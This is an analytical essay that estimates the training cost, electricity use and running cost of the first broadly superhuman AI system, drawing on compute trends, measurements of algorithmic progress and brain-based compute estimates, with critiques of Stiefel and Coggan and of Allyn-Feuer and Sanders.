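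Reversible computing could in principle get past Landauer's limit. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it doesn't have to erase anything. It also has to recover the energy stored in its transistors and wires, which ordinary chips turn into heat at every switch. Designers can do this with adiabatic switching, which charges and discharges the circuit gradually. Ho and colleagues left it out of their estimate because it would require a substantial redesign of the hardware and is very hard to build into ordinary digital chips. In *A path toward ultra-low-energy computing* (2016), DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues argue that the familiar limit rests on assumptions about the computers of the 1960s, and that a different kind of machine could improve much further before reaching its own limit.

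## Will the first superhuman systems be expensive? The argument step by step

Spending and electricity use behind the largest machines have grown so fast that the first broadly superhuman system could be very expensive. "Broadly superhuman" here means that it outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work, not just at one game or one kind of problem. The argument for a high price has four steps:

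1. The system will first appear near the largest computing budget of its day.
2. The computing power of that budget has grown faster than cost-efficiency and energy efficiency.
3. So the later the system arrives, the more money and power its creation takes.
4. Running it is expensive too.

The first superhuman system will probably be expensive to create, although better algorithms should make it much cheaper than hardware trends alone imply. It need not be expensive to run, because the machine that trained it could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, unless the system needs to reason at great length to get superhuman results.

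### Does the first system need the largest budget?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has made a strong version of the claim in the first step. In an essay that the website AI for Less Suffering quotes, he predicted that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates how much compute a transformative system needs, then projects algorithms, investment and chip prices to find the year in which a developer could afford it. A forecast like this builds in the same idea, because it assumes that the first system uses the whole budget.

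Some evidence supports the assumption. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that progress in the best language models came mainly from training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold. Algorithmic improvements shared by all developers made compute only 7.5 times as effective over the same period. But developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed to reach a given ability, so the largest budget doesn't guarantee the best model. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched its performance with roughly a fifth of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. "Near the largest budget" can therefore only mean within a factor of five or ten.

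A developer or government could also pay for a training run much larger than today's largest. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that a leading run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity.

The need for new algorithms would weaken the first step more than a lack of money would. Epoch AI says that extrapolating compute can't predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task, because nobody knows how much more compute that takes or whether it also takes new algorithms. If it does, computing may be plentiful by the time someone finds them, and the first system could be cheap.

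Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives a reason to doubt this. The most important algorithmic advances have needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Training models to reason step by step, for example, would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. So new ideas tend to come from people who already have large machines, but the ideas behind the first superhuman systems could be an exception.

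### How much computing better algorithms save

Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 3-fold to 60-fold, mostly because they measure different things.

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper used more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much compute a model needed to predict text with a given accuracy. That amount halved about every eight months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not later work such as training the model to reason.

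Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at 6 by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability. They assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much ability extra compute adds and b rises as algorithms improve. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models in one family share their algorithms and data and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The weak point is k, since one LLaMA family gives a factor of 4 and another gives 20.

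The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. For each level of ability, Scher recorded the least compute that any model from 2023 to 2025 had needed to reach it so far, and fitted a line to see how fast that amount fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average using his own weights was 57-fold. Results for single levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, so the method is very noisy.

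Rohin Shah, who worked on the 6-fold estimate, objected in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that two unusually wasteful models were responsible for the result. When Scher removed them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still considered the estimate too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. But his own forecast for one ability level implied a 13-fold fall within a year.

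| What the estimate measures | Yearly saving | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text, pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | about 2 to 5 |
| Ability across 38 benchmarks, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Cheapest model to match an ability already reached, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's overall guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Scher's figures describe catching up to an existing capability, which is easier than reaching it first because a developer can train a small model on the output of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of its training compute. The builder of the first superhuman system has no stronger model to copy, so the lower estimates are more relevant to that case. The higher ones matter for later developers, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites the whole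 range from 3 to 60 because it is about people who could one day train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters.

Even 3-fold a year may be too high for a fixed budget. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which questions claims of steady exponential gains, cites nanochat, a small project that matches GPT-2 at one six-hundredth of the training cost. Over roughly seven years, the cost fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of perhaps 1.4 a year, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for algorithms and data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates and puts the low end of its range at 1.9.

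Experiments suggest why small models gained less. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient with 10^15 FLOP of training and 26 times with 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, but this is a long extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP. If it is even roughly right, much of the measured progress in algorithms came from using a few good ideas on ever larger machines.

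This would strengthen the case that the first system needs a large budget, because a developer who stopped buying compute would also lose much of the benefit of new algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which ability eventually stops rising if compute stops growing, however good the algorithms become. Better data may depend less on scale, and Epoch AI suspects that data explains much of the recent progress.

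### Where the savings went

Developers have spent the savings on more capable models. Amodei writes that gains in cost-efficiency end up "entirely devoted to training smarter models", because a more intelligent system is so valuable. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said that the cost of a given level of quality was falling roughly 4-fold a year, but that spending had grown faster. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* predicts that this will continue, with compute taking a growing share of the economy.

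Training costs support this argument. With yearly savings of 3-fold from algorithms and 1.43-fold from hardware, training GPT-4 again would have cost about $1.3 million by the time Grok 4 came out, down from $40 million originally. Grok 4 itself cost about $490 million to train.

Developers' incentive to spend the savings on larger models can change. They will stop if larger models are no longer worth the extra money, or if nobody will lend them more. Epoch AI also notes that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute.

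### Does a later arrival cost more?

The claim that computing power has grown faster than efficiency is the best supported of the four. The performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while cost-efficiency and energy efficiency each grew about 1.3-fold a year.

Forecasters expect the gap to last. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, Dean (2025) projects that the leading company's computing power will grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, with performance per dollar growing by 1.4 and spending by 2.4. He assumes that energy efficiency will grow by only 1.26 a year, and projects that the company will use about 10 GW of power by the end of 2027. Epoch AI projects that the power needed for leading AI systems will grow by a factor of 2.1 a year. Dean was too optimistic about NVIDIA's Rubin chip, which he expected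 to perform 6,000 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits. NVIDIA rates it at 4,000.

Better algorithms bring the date of arrival forward and so reduce the price. Suppose that a broadly superhuman system would need 1,000 times Grok 4's training compute if developers still used the algorithms of 2025. The figure of 1,000 is invented. Training compute grows 5-fold a year, and algorithms make each operation a times as effective each year, so developers reach the target after

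years = ln 1,000 / ln(5 × a)

The table starts from Grok 4's cost and its estimated 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity. It assumes that training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year and that energy efficiency improves by a factor of 1.34.

| Yearly saving from algorithms | Years to reach the target | Training cost | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | $106 billion | 88 TWh |
| 3-fold | 2.6 | $12 billion | 9 TWh |
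| 6-fold | 2.0 | $6 billion | 4.5 TWh |
| 16-fold | 1.6 | $3.5 billion | 2.5 TWh |

Better algorithms greatly lower the price, but the first system still costs at least seven times as much as Grok 4, even if algorithms improve at a rate that probably applies only to developers following the leader.

Whether a later system costs more depends on why it is delayed. A harder problem raises the cost. If better algorithms cut the compute needed 6-fold each year, a target ten times as high takes eight months longer to reach and costs $15 billion instead of $6 billion. But if developers could already build the system and chose to wait a year, the price would fall from $6 billion to about $700 million, because the algorithms would need a sixth of the compute and each dollar would buy 1.43 times as much.

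The third step therefore holds for forecasts. If budgets keep growing until 2040, someone who expects superhuman AI in that year should expect a higher cost than someone who expects it in 2028. It doesn't follow that delaying a particular system makes it more expensive.

### What Grok 4's training took

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. It calculated this figure in two ways, from rental prices and from the chips' loss of value during training plus the cost of power.

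To estimate electricity use, Epoch AI applied the same power formula as Pilz and colleagues to the 246 million chip-hours and added 20% for cooling and power conversion. It then took three-quarters of the total, because machines in training draw about that share of their peak power on average. The result is about 310 GWh, as much energy as 3,800 Americans use in a year for all purposes, including fuel. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity cost $25–62 million, or 5–13% of the total bill.

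These are rough figures, since xAI has made only vague statements about the training run. They are also for training alone.

### How many copies the training machine can run

Training uses up money and electricity, but the machine remains. A developer who owns it can then use it to run the finished model, while one who rented it has to pay for more time.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days. This is somewhat more than Grok 4's training would have used at 40% of peak 16-bit performance, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the machine sustains

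5 × 10^26 / 8.64 × 10^6 = 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Each token takes about two operations for every active parameter, meaning every parameter that the model uses for that token. With 10^12 active parameters, that is 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. A copy that writes 10 tokens a second needs 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and the machine can run

5.8 × 10^19 / 2 × 10^13 = 2.9 million copies

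The number is so large because models are trained on a vast amount of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and generating one takes two, so the compute used in training could generate three tokens for every training token. In this example, the model would have been trained on 83 trillion tokens and could generate 250 trillion in another 100 days.

In practice the machine would run fewer copies, because the calculation assumes that it runs models as efficiently as it trains them. At 40% of peak performance, it would consist of about 146,000 H100s, each running 20 copies. Dean uses 10% for OpenAI's public services in 2024, which would reduce the total to 720,000 copies.

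Memory can be a tighter limit. Each copy has to store the text it is working on in a form the chip can use quickly. Dean's figures imply that this takes 25 gigabytes per copy for a model with 10 trillion parameters working on 20,000 tokens. If copies of the smaller model needed as much, an H100 would have room for at most three, and the whole machine for about 440,000.

Running a copy is cheap in all these cases. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, each copy costs 10 cents an hour when a chip runs 20 copies, 40 cents when it runs five and 67 cents when it runs three. The total bill can still be large, since Epoch AI expects running a model over its lifetime to take about as much compute as training it.

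### Karnofsky's version and AI 2027's

Holden Karnofsky made a similar calculation in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, where he argued that AI systems no smarter than people could be dangerous because there would be so many of them. He assumed that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036 and take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. He took these figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which bases its estimates partly on the human brain. At that speed, 10^30 FLOP would run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the compute used for training could run several hundred million copies for a year each.

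The 100-day example gives only 0.8 million copies for a year, about 400 times fewer than Karnofsky's, because his system takes 2,000 times as much compute to train but only five times as much to run. At the H100 rental price above, 10^30 FLOP would cost $1.4 trillion, or about $50 billion in 2036 if computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 a year. He notes that a later date would mean even more copies. On his assumptions, the more a system costs to create, the more copies of it the machine that trained it can run.

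In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that the resources used to train a system will also run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches the clusters planned for about 2027. In his summary, Dean forecasts that by the end of 2027, a million copies of a superintelligent system will run on just 6% of one company's computing, each thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second.

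Dean's own table has 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second, about half the total output in the summary. The model has 2 trillion parameters, and the copies run on the equivalent of a million H100s. They would need 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP/s, slightly more than the 16-bit peak of a million H100s and about half the 8-bit peak. The million copies in the summary would need all of the 8-bit peak. Dean counts memory bandwidth instead of operations and assumes specialised chips with plenty of bandwidth, so the table's numbers may be possible, but the summary's look too high.

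His forecast also depends on the model shrinking from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable. If it stayed at 10 trillion, the same chips could run only about 120,000 copies at that speed. With the smaller model, his figures imply that each copy would cost only about $2 an hour. He expects the company to spend $45 billion on computing in the last quarter of 2027, and six per cent of that, divided among 600,000 copies, is $4,500 each for the three months.

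### When each task needs long reasoning

A system with a low price per hour can still be expensive per task. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers can improve results further by running many attempts in parallel and choosing the best.

With the model in the 100-day example, an answer of 1,000 tokens costs between a third of a cent and about one cent. If a hard problem takes 100 attempts of a million tokens each, the same model needs 2 × 10^20 FLOP, which costs about $280 if the chips run at 40% of their peak and $1,100 at 10%. That is 100,000 times the price of the short answer. Some early reasoning systems did cost thousands of dollars per task.

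Repeated attempts also reduce the effective number of copies. If all superhuman work took 100 attempts, 2.9 million copies would do the work of 29,000, or of about 7,000 at the lower utilisation. That is still a large workforce for one company, but far smaller than Karnofsky's hundreds of millions.

Long reasoning also weakens the evidence that algorithms have made AI cheaper. In his exchange with Scher, Shah pointed out that training compute used to be a good measure of what an ability cost, but reasoning models can get better results by using more compute each time they run. Some of the measured savings in training may therefore be costs that developers have moved to running the model.

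The first three steps hold with qualifications. The first system will probably need one of the largest budgets of its day, unless a new idea lets developers do much more with existing computing. The harder the problem is, the later the system will arrive and the more it will cost. The fourth step isn't true in general, but it holds for systems that are superhuman only when they reason for a very long time. The first systems may well be of that kind, because a developer can pay for extra reasoning before anyone has trained a model that doesn't need it.

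## Estimates based on the human brain

Researchers can estimate what a superhuman system will cost to run from today's AI models or from the human brain, which does everything people can do on about 20 watts. For the brain, they estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to match it, then use the efficiency of current hardware to convert that number into watts and dollars. On one central estimate, a single H100 would be fast enough and would cost about $2 an hour. At the other extreme, some researchers argue that a superintelligent machine would need far more electricity than the United States can generate.

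### From synapses to operations per second

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, finds it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when AI might match people.

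The range comes mainly from counting signals. Neurons send each other electrical spikes across junctions called synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and a spike reaches each one between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses every second. Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes a second, but the brain doesn't have enough energy to sustain that rate. By one calculation Carlsmith cites, even an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

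At its simplest, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which a computer can represent with one addition. Carlsmith's high figure is 100 operations per spike, which covers another researcher's estimate of 40 for how the signal changes over 20 milliseconds and leaves some room for any missed details. One to 100 operations per spike gives the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

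A computer also has to calculate when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the computer may have to repeat this calculation every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives. The amount of computation required depends on how detailed the neuron model is.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|
| Simple function used in AI models, updated every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
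| Izhikevich's simplified spiking model | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks currents of ions | 10^17 |
| Artificial network that imitates a detailed neuron model | 10^21 |
| The detailed neuron model itself | 10^24 (very rough) |

Carlsmith's best guess is that the Hodgkin–Huxley model is already more detailed than necessary, partly because simpler models predict the spikes of real neurons fairly well. But neuroscientists disagree. When he wrote, they could not make a simulated *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, behave like the real animal across a wide range of conditions.

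Other methods provide a rough check. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing needed to do the job of the retina and scaled it up to the whole brain, which gave 10^14 calculations per second. Carlsmith gives this estimate less weight because the retina may not be typical of the brain.

Under Landauer's limit, a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, enough for about 10^21 operations on 8-bit numbers. Carlsmith thinks a machine is unlikely to need more computation than such limits allow to match the brain, though he doesn't consider the argument airtight. The true figure is probably much lower, because one estimate he cites is that synapses and neurons use 10^5 to 10^8 times the theoretical minimum energy. Dividing by those factors leaves 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^16 bits a second. This is close to the range from counting spikes, although bits and FLOPs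 are not equivalent.

All these figures estimate how much computing would be enough with the right software, which may be more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs by studying an old one. If the old bridge used 100,000 bricks, that many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

### Converting the estimate into watts and dollars

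One H100 matches Carlsmith's central figure at its 16-bit peak and draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the site's other power use. The table uses an electricity price of $0.10 per kilowatt-hour and a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, which includes electricity.

| FLOP/s needed | H100s | Power | Electricity per hour | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.01 | 15 W | $0.0015 | $0.02 |
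| 10^15 | 1 | 1.5 kW | $0.15 | $2 |
| 10^17 | 100 | 150 kW | $15 | $200 |
| 10^21 | 1 million | 1.5 GW | $150,000 | $2 million |

At the bottom of the range, the H100 uses slightly less power than a brain, but at the top the machine costs more per hour than most professionals. Carlsmith thinks a machine is unlikely to need more computing power than the level in the last row. The largest sites can reach that level, since Colossus 2 has a 16-bit peak of about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s, but running one system would take the whole site.

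Suppose an employer would pay $25 an hour for the machine's work. If computing per dollar improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, a machine that costs $200 an hour will fall to that price in about six years, and one that costs $2 million an hour will take about 34. Uncertainty in the brain estimates therefore affects the timing far more than disagreement about chip prices does.

These figures assume that chips run at their peak. At 40% of peak, every cost is 2.5 times as high. But newer chips are more efficient, especially if low-precision numbers are good enough. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough for signals at synapses. At 8 bits, a site full of NVIDIA's Rubin chips needs about 140 watts for 10^15 FLOP/s, or seven times the power a brain uses.

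Memory may be a bigger problem. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses takes 100 terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Keeping these values in fast memory would therefore take 1,250 H100s, which cost $2,500 an hour to rent, even if one chip could do the arithmetic. The cost per copy of the system falls towards $2 an hour if 1,250 copies can share the same stored values, as copies of today's language models do. Copies that each changed their own synapses as they learned could not share them as easily. Carlsmith leaves such limits out of his estimate and warns that a real machine would have to work within them.

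Energy efficiency matters less to this cost than the contrast with a 20-watt brain suggests. A machine that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 200 kilowatts, and its electricity would cost $20 an hour, which is within the range of ordinary wages in rich countries. The chips are the larger expense, because 200 kilowatts is enough for about 133 H100s, which together rent for $267 an hour.

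### The claim that energy rules out superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, come to the opposite conclusion. They argue that a superintelligence on present hardware would need far more power than any industrial country produces. Their estimate is

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

where

- E_brain is the power of one human brain, which they put at 12 watts;
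- f is the number of times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same work, 2.7 × 10^13;
- G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to beat, 8 billion;
- s is the margin by which it has to beat them, 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

The product is 7.8 × 10^24 watts, or about 2% of the power output of the Sun. If the machine has to beat only one person, G is 1 and the product is 9.7 × 10^14 watts. That is about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States, which was 1.2 × 10^12 watts in 2022.

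The estimate depends almost entirely on f, which comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. The project's supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons. Stiefel and Coggan multiply this by ten for a mouse brain and by another thousand for a human brain, which gives 2.7 gigawatts. The simulation took over eight hours to reproduce one second of brain activity, so they multiply by a further 30,000 to reach real-time speed.

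The paper divides 2.7 GW by 12 watts and gets 9 × 10^8, which is four times the correct value of 2.25 × 10^8. With the correct value, f is about 6.8 × 10^12, and a machine three times as capable as one person would need 2.4 × 10^14 watts. That is still about 200 times American generating capacity, so correcting the error is not enough to make a superintelligent machine feasible.

The hardware was also inefficient by current standards. By the paper's figures, the Blue Brain machine performed about 5 gigaFLOP/s per watt, while the best exascale supercomputers reach 50 to 60 on Linpack. Using hardware that efficient might reduce the power needed another ten-fold.

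Multiplying by the world's population is harder to defend. A system can outperform the best people at nearly all intellectual work without matching the combined thinking of everyone alive, most of whom are working on other things. Stiefel and Coggan say that a group's output doesn't rise in proportion to its size, and they offer the number as a rough stand-in. Their one-person case is more relevant to what the first superhuman system needs.

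### Does a machine have to simulate neurons?

The value of f measures how inefficiently a computer imitates neurons. It measures the inefficiency of artificial intelligence only if an intelligent machine needs roughly as much computation as that imitation does. Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but argue that it must do the same amount of computation. They compare this to a car and an ox, which operate differently but must do the same work to pull a cart a given distance.

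The comparison with pulling a cart fails because physics fixes the work required, while the computing a task takes depends on the method. A person multiplying two long numbers uses billions of neurons and may take minutes, but a chip does it almost instantly with a few thousand transistors. Stiefel and Coggan exclude such cases by treating intelligence as equivalent only when the amount and complexity of computation are similar, so their conclusion is partly a matter of definition.

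The simulation also does more computing than a brain could. At the speed given for the Blue Brain machine, simulating each second of human brain activity would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Landauer's limit would allow a 20-watt brain only about 10^21 operations in that time. Most of the simulation's work must therefore go into reproducing physical details, such as currents flowing through a neuron's branches, that occur in a real neuron without any calculation.

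Stiefel and Coggan consider a less detailed copy of the brain, which they suppose might use a thousandth of the energy. They say this would reduce the problem without solving it. But a thousandth of their one-person figure is 970 GW, less than the generating capacity of the United States. Correcting the division lowers this to about 240 GW, and using hardware ten times as efficient lowers it to 24 GW. That is about ten times the planned power of the largest site now under construction, so such a machine would be very hard to build, but it is no longer physically absurd. If a machine can leave out still more detail, as the simpler neuron models in Carlsmith's table do, the power falls by several more factors of ten.

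Simulation remains relevant to anyone who wants to copy a particular brain, or who doubts that any simpler method can reproduce all human abilities. Nobody has yet shown that one can, but we can't determine whether it's possible from the energy a detailed simulation uses.

### A 0.4% chance of cheap human-level AI by 2043

In their 2023 essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also start from the brain but don't assume that a machine has to imitate it. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the essay for an Open Philanthropy contest that asked how likely it was that, by 2043, AI would be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They list ten conditions and give each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

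| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't delay it past 2043 | 70% |
| Caution prompted by AI itself doesn't | 90% |
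| War doesn't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The forecast explicitly excludes superhuman systems that are too expensive for widespread use, and its condition about robots concerns physical work, so 0.4% is not an estimate for superhuman AI in general. A first, very expensive system could appear well before 2043 without contradicting the forecast.

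The lowest probability is for cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain and multiply it by 100,000. A factor of 1,000 accounts for the complexity of real neurons, because it took an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate one. The other factor of 100 comes from assuming that a neuron computes whether to fire about 100 times a second, even though it fires only about once a second. The result is 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, which they say would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour on H100s at $2.50 an hour each.

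They then allow for AI needing much more or much less computing than a brain by assigning a 10% chance to each of ten levels, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less to 10^25 or more. For hardware, they give a 50% chance that computing per dollar improves about 10-fold, 40% for 100-fold, 8% for 1,000-fold or more and 2% for no improvement. The combinations that cost less than $25 an hour have a total probability of 15.6%, which they round to 16%.

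That figure is sensitive to the exact cost threshold. Because both scales move in steps of ten, several combinations cost almost exactly $25, and together they have a 10% chance. Counting them as successes would raise the figure to about 26%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also seem slightly cautious about hardware. They extrapolate growth in computing per dollar of about 27% a year, which gives a 38-fold improvement in 15 years. At the 41% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for NVIDIA's data-centre chips, the improvement would be more than 170-fold. But even another 100-fold improvement in hardware would be far short of the 100,000-fold that their estimate requires. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are therefore almost certain that if human-cost AI arrives by 2043, it will be because AI needs far less computing than the brain.

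### How many operations for each spike?

Their brain estimate implies 100,000 to 1 million operations for every spike through a synapse, compared with 1 to 100 in Carlsmith's range. One objection is that a model of everything a neuron does may include many details that don't affect thought. Synapses contain hundreds of proteins, but they also have to grow, repair themselves and save energy, so their complexity doesn't show that each spike involves a complex calculation.

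Machine vision gives some reason to prefer the lower figures. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture. If a brain performs 10^20 FLOP/s and devotes 1% of that to recognising the same picture for one second, it uses 100 million times as many FLOP as the network. Human vision does far more than classify pictures, but it is hard to believe that this explains such a large difference.

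Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that they use the brain only as a starting point, and their wide range allows for AI needing either less or more computing than a brain. It could need less because it could use efficient special-purpose methods and leave out abilities its task doesn't require. An AI that answers telephones, for example, doesn't need a sense of smell. It could need more because evolution has had a long time to make brains efficient, while early versions of a technology are usually wasteful.

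Each tenfold reduction in the brain estimate, with the same spread around it, adds about 10 percentage points to the 16% probability of meeting this condition. Lowering the estimate to 10^15–10^16 FLOP/s raises that probability to about 66%. The chance of meeting all ten conditions then rises from 0.4% to only 1.6%, because the other nine probabilities stay the same.

### Are the ten conditions separate?

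The low total therefore results as much from multiplying the probabilities as from the estimate based on the brain. Multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions is valid if each one assumes that the others have been met, but people find it hard to imagine such a world and tend to judge by present circumstances. The conditions also affect one another. An algorithm that needs very little computing makes AI cheaper, reduces the number of chips the world has to build and leaves more time to recover from a war. A fixed list of conditions can't easily show how a large success in one makes up for a shortfall in another.

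Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate this criticism. They concede that any framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say they did adjust each one. For instance, their 46% for chips and power is substantially higher than it would be if AI were not on the way. They also assume that AI progress makes war and regulation more likely, because governments will react to it. They put the chance of a depression at about 10% over 20 years and assume that half of such depressions would delay AI past 2043, which leaves a 95% chance that no depression does so.

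This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't show that the adjustments are large enough. The condition on chips and power is a useful test. If AI needs only Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s per worker, replacing 100 million workers would take 100 million H100s and 150 GW, an eighth of American generating capacity. So production could remain an obstacle even when one worker's share of the hardware costs $2 an hour. If production were certain to keep up, the total would rise again, from 1.6% to about 3.6%.

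### What later AI systems add

Carlsmith's examples of tasks that a brain can do were writing code for a complex software problem within an hour and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, within six hours. Language models now do much of this kind of work, so a rough comparison is possible.

At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 2 × 10^19 FLOP in six hours. A language model with an assumed 10^12 active parameters uses about a tenth of that to write a million tokens of reasoning, and 100 such attempts use about nine times as much as the brain. Both amounts fall within the six-hour range for brain estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. A brain at 10^20 FLOP/s would use about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in six hours, or 10,000 times as much as the 100 attempts together.

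A machine seems able to match people at written work with far less computing than the highest brain estimates imply. Those estimates could still be right about the brain, since the machine may use a better method. This result also doesn't show how much hardware a system needs to do everything a person can, including moving a body through an unfamiliar place, because a model can do well at mathematics and still lack some ability that takes most of the brain's computing.

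Comparisons with human learning give less reason to expect that human-level AI will be cheap. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 30 years. Rented H100s running at 40% of their peak would supply that for about $1.4 million. The largest training runs have probably used more than 100 times as much computing, and training Grok 4 cost about 350 times as much. Yet language models still learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Matching the brain's computing power is evidently not enough to make a machine learn as efficiently as a person.

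## What superhuman results cost at first, and how fast the cost fell

When an AI system first matches or beats people at a task, each result can cost far more than a person would charge, but the price usually falls fast. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model solved three-quarters of a set of reasoning puzzles at about $26 each. Eleven months later, a Google model did as well at 49 cents per puzzle. Developers have moved on to harder problems, so the most impressive results of 2026 still cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each.

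### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes a machine with 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips that could only play chess. Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, for a combined peak of about a billion. Design slides from the chip conference Hot Chips give an average of 200 million, about a fifth of that peak.

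IBM's *Deep Blue* gives the machine's processing speed as 11.38 gigaFLOP/s, about 1% of what the fastest supercomputer achieved in 1997. This figure leaves out most of the computation, because the chess chips did hardly any floating-point arithmetic. Hsu calculates that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what a chip did for one position. At 200 million positions a second, that is up to 8 trillion instructions a second. An instruction isn't the same as a FLOP, but without its special chips Deep Blue might well have needed more computing power than any supercomputer had in 1997.

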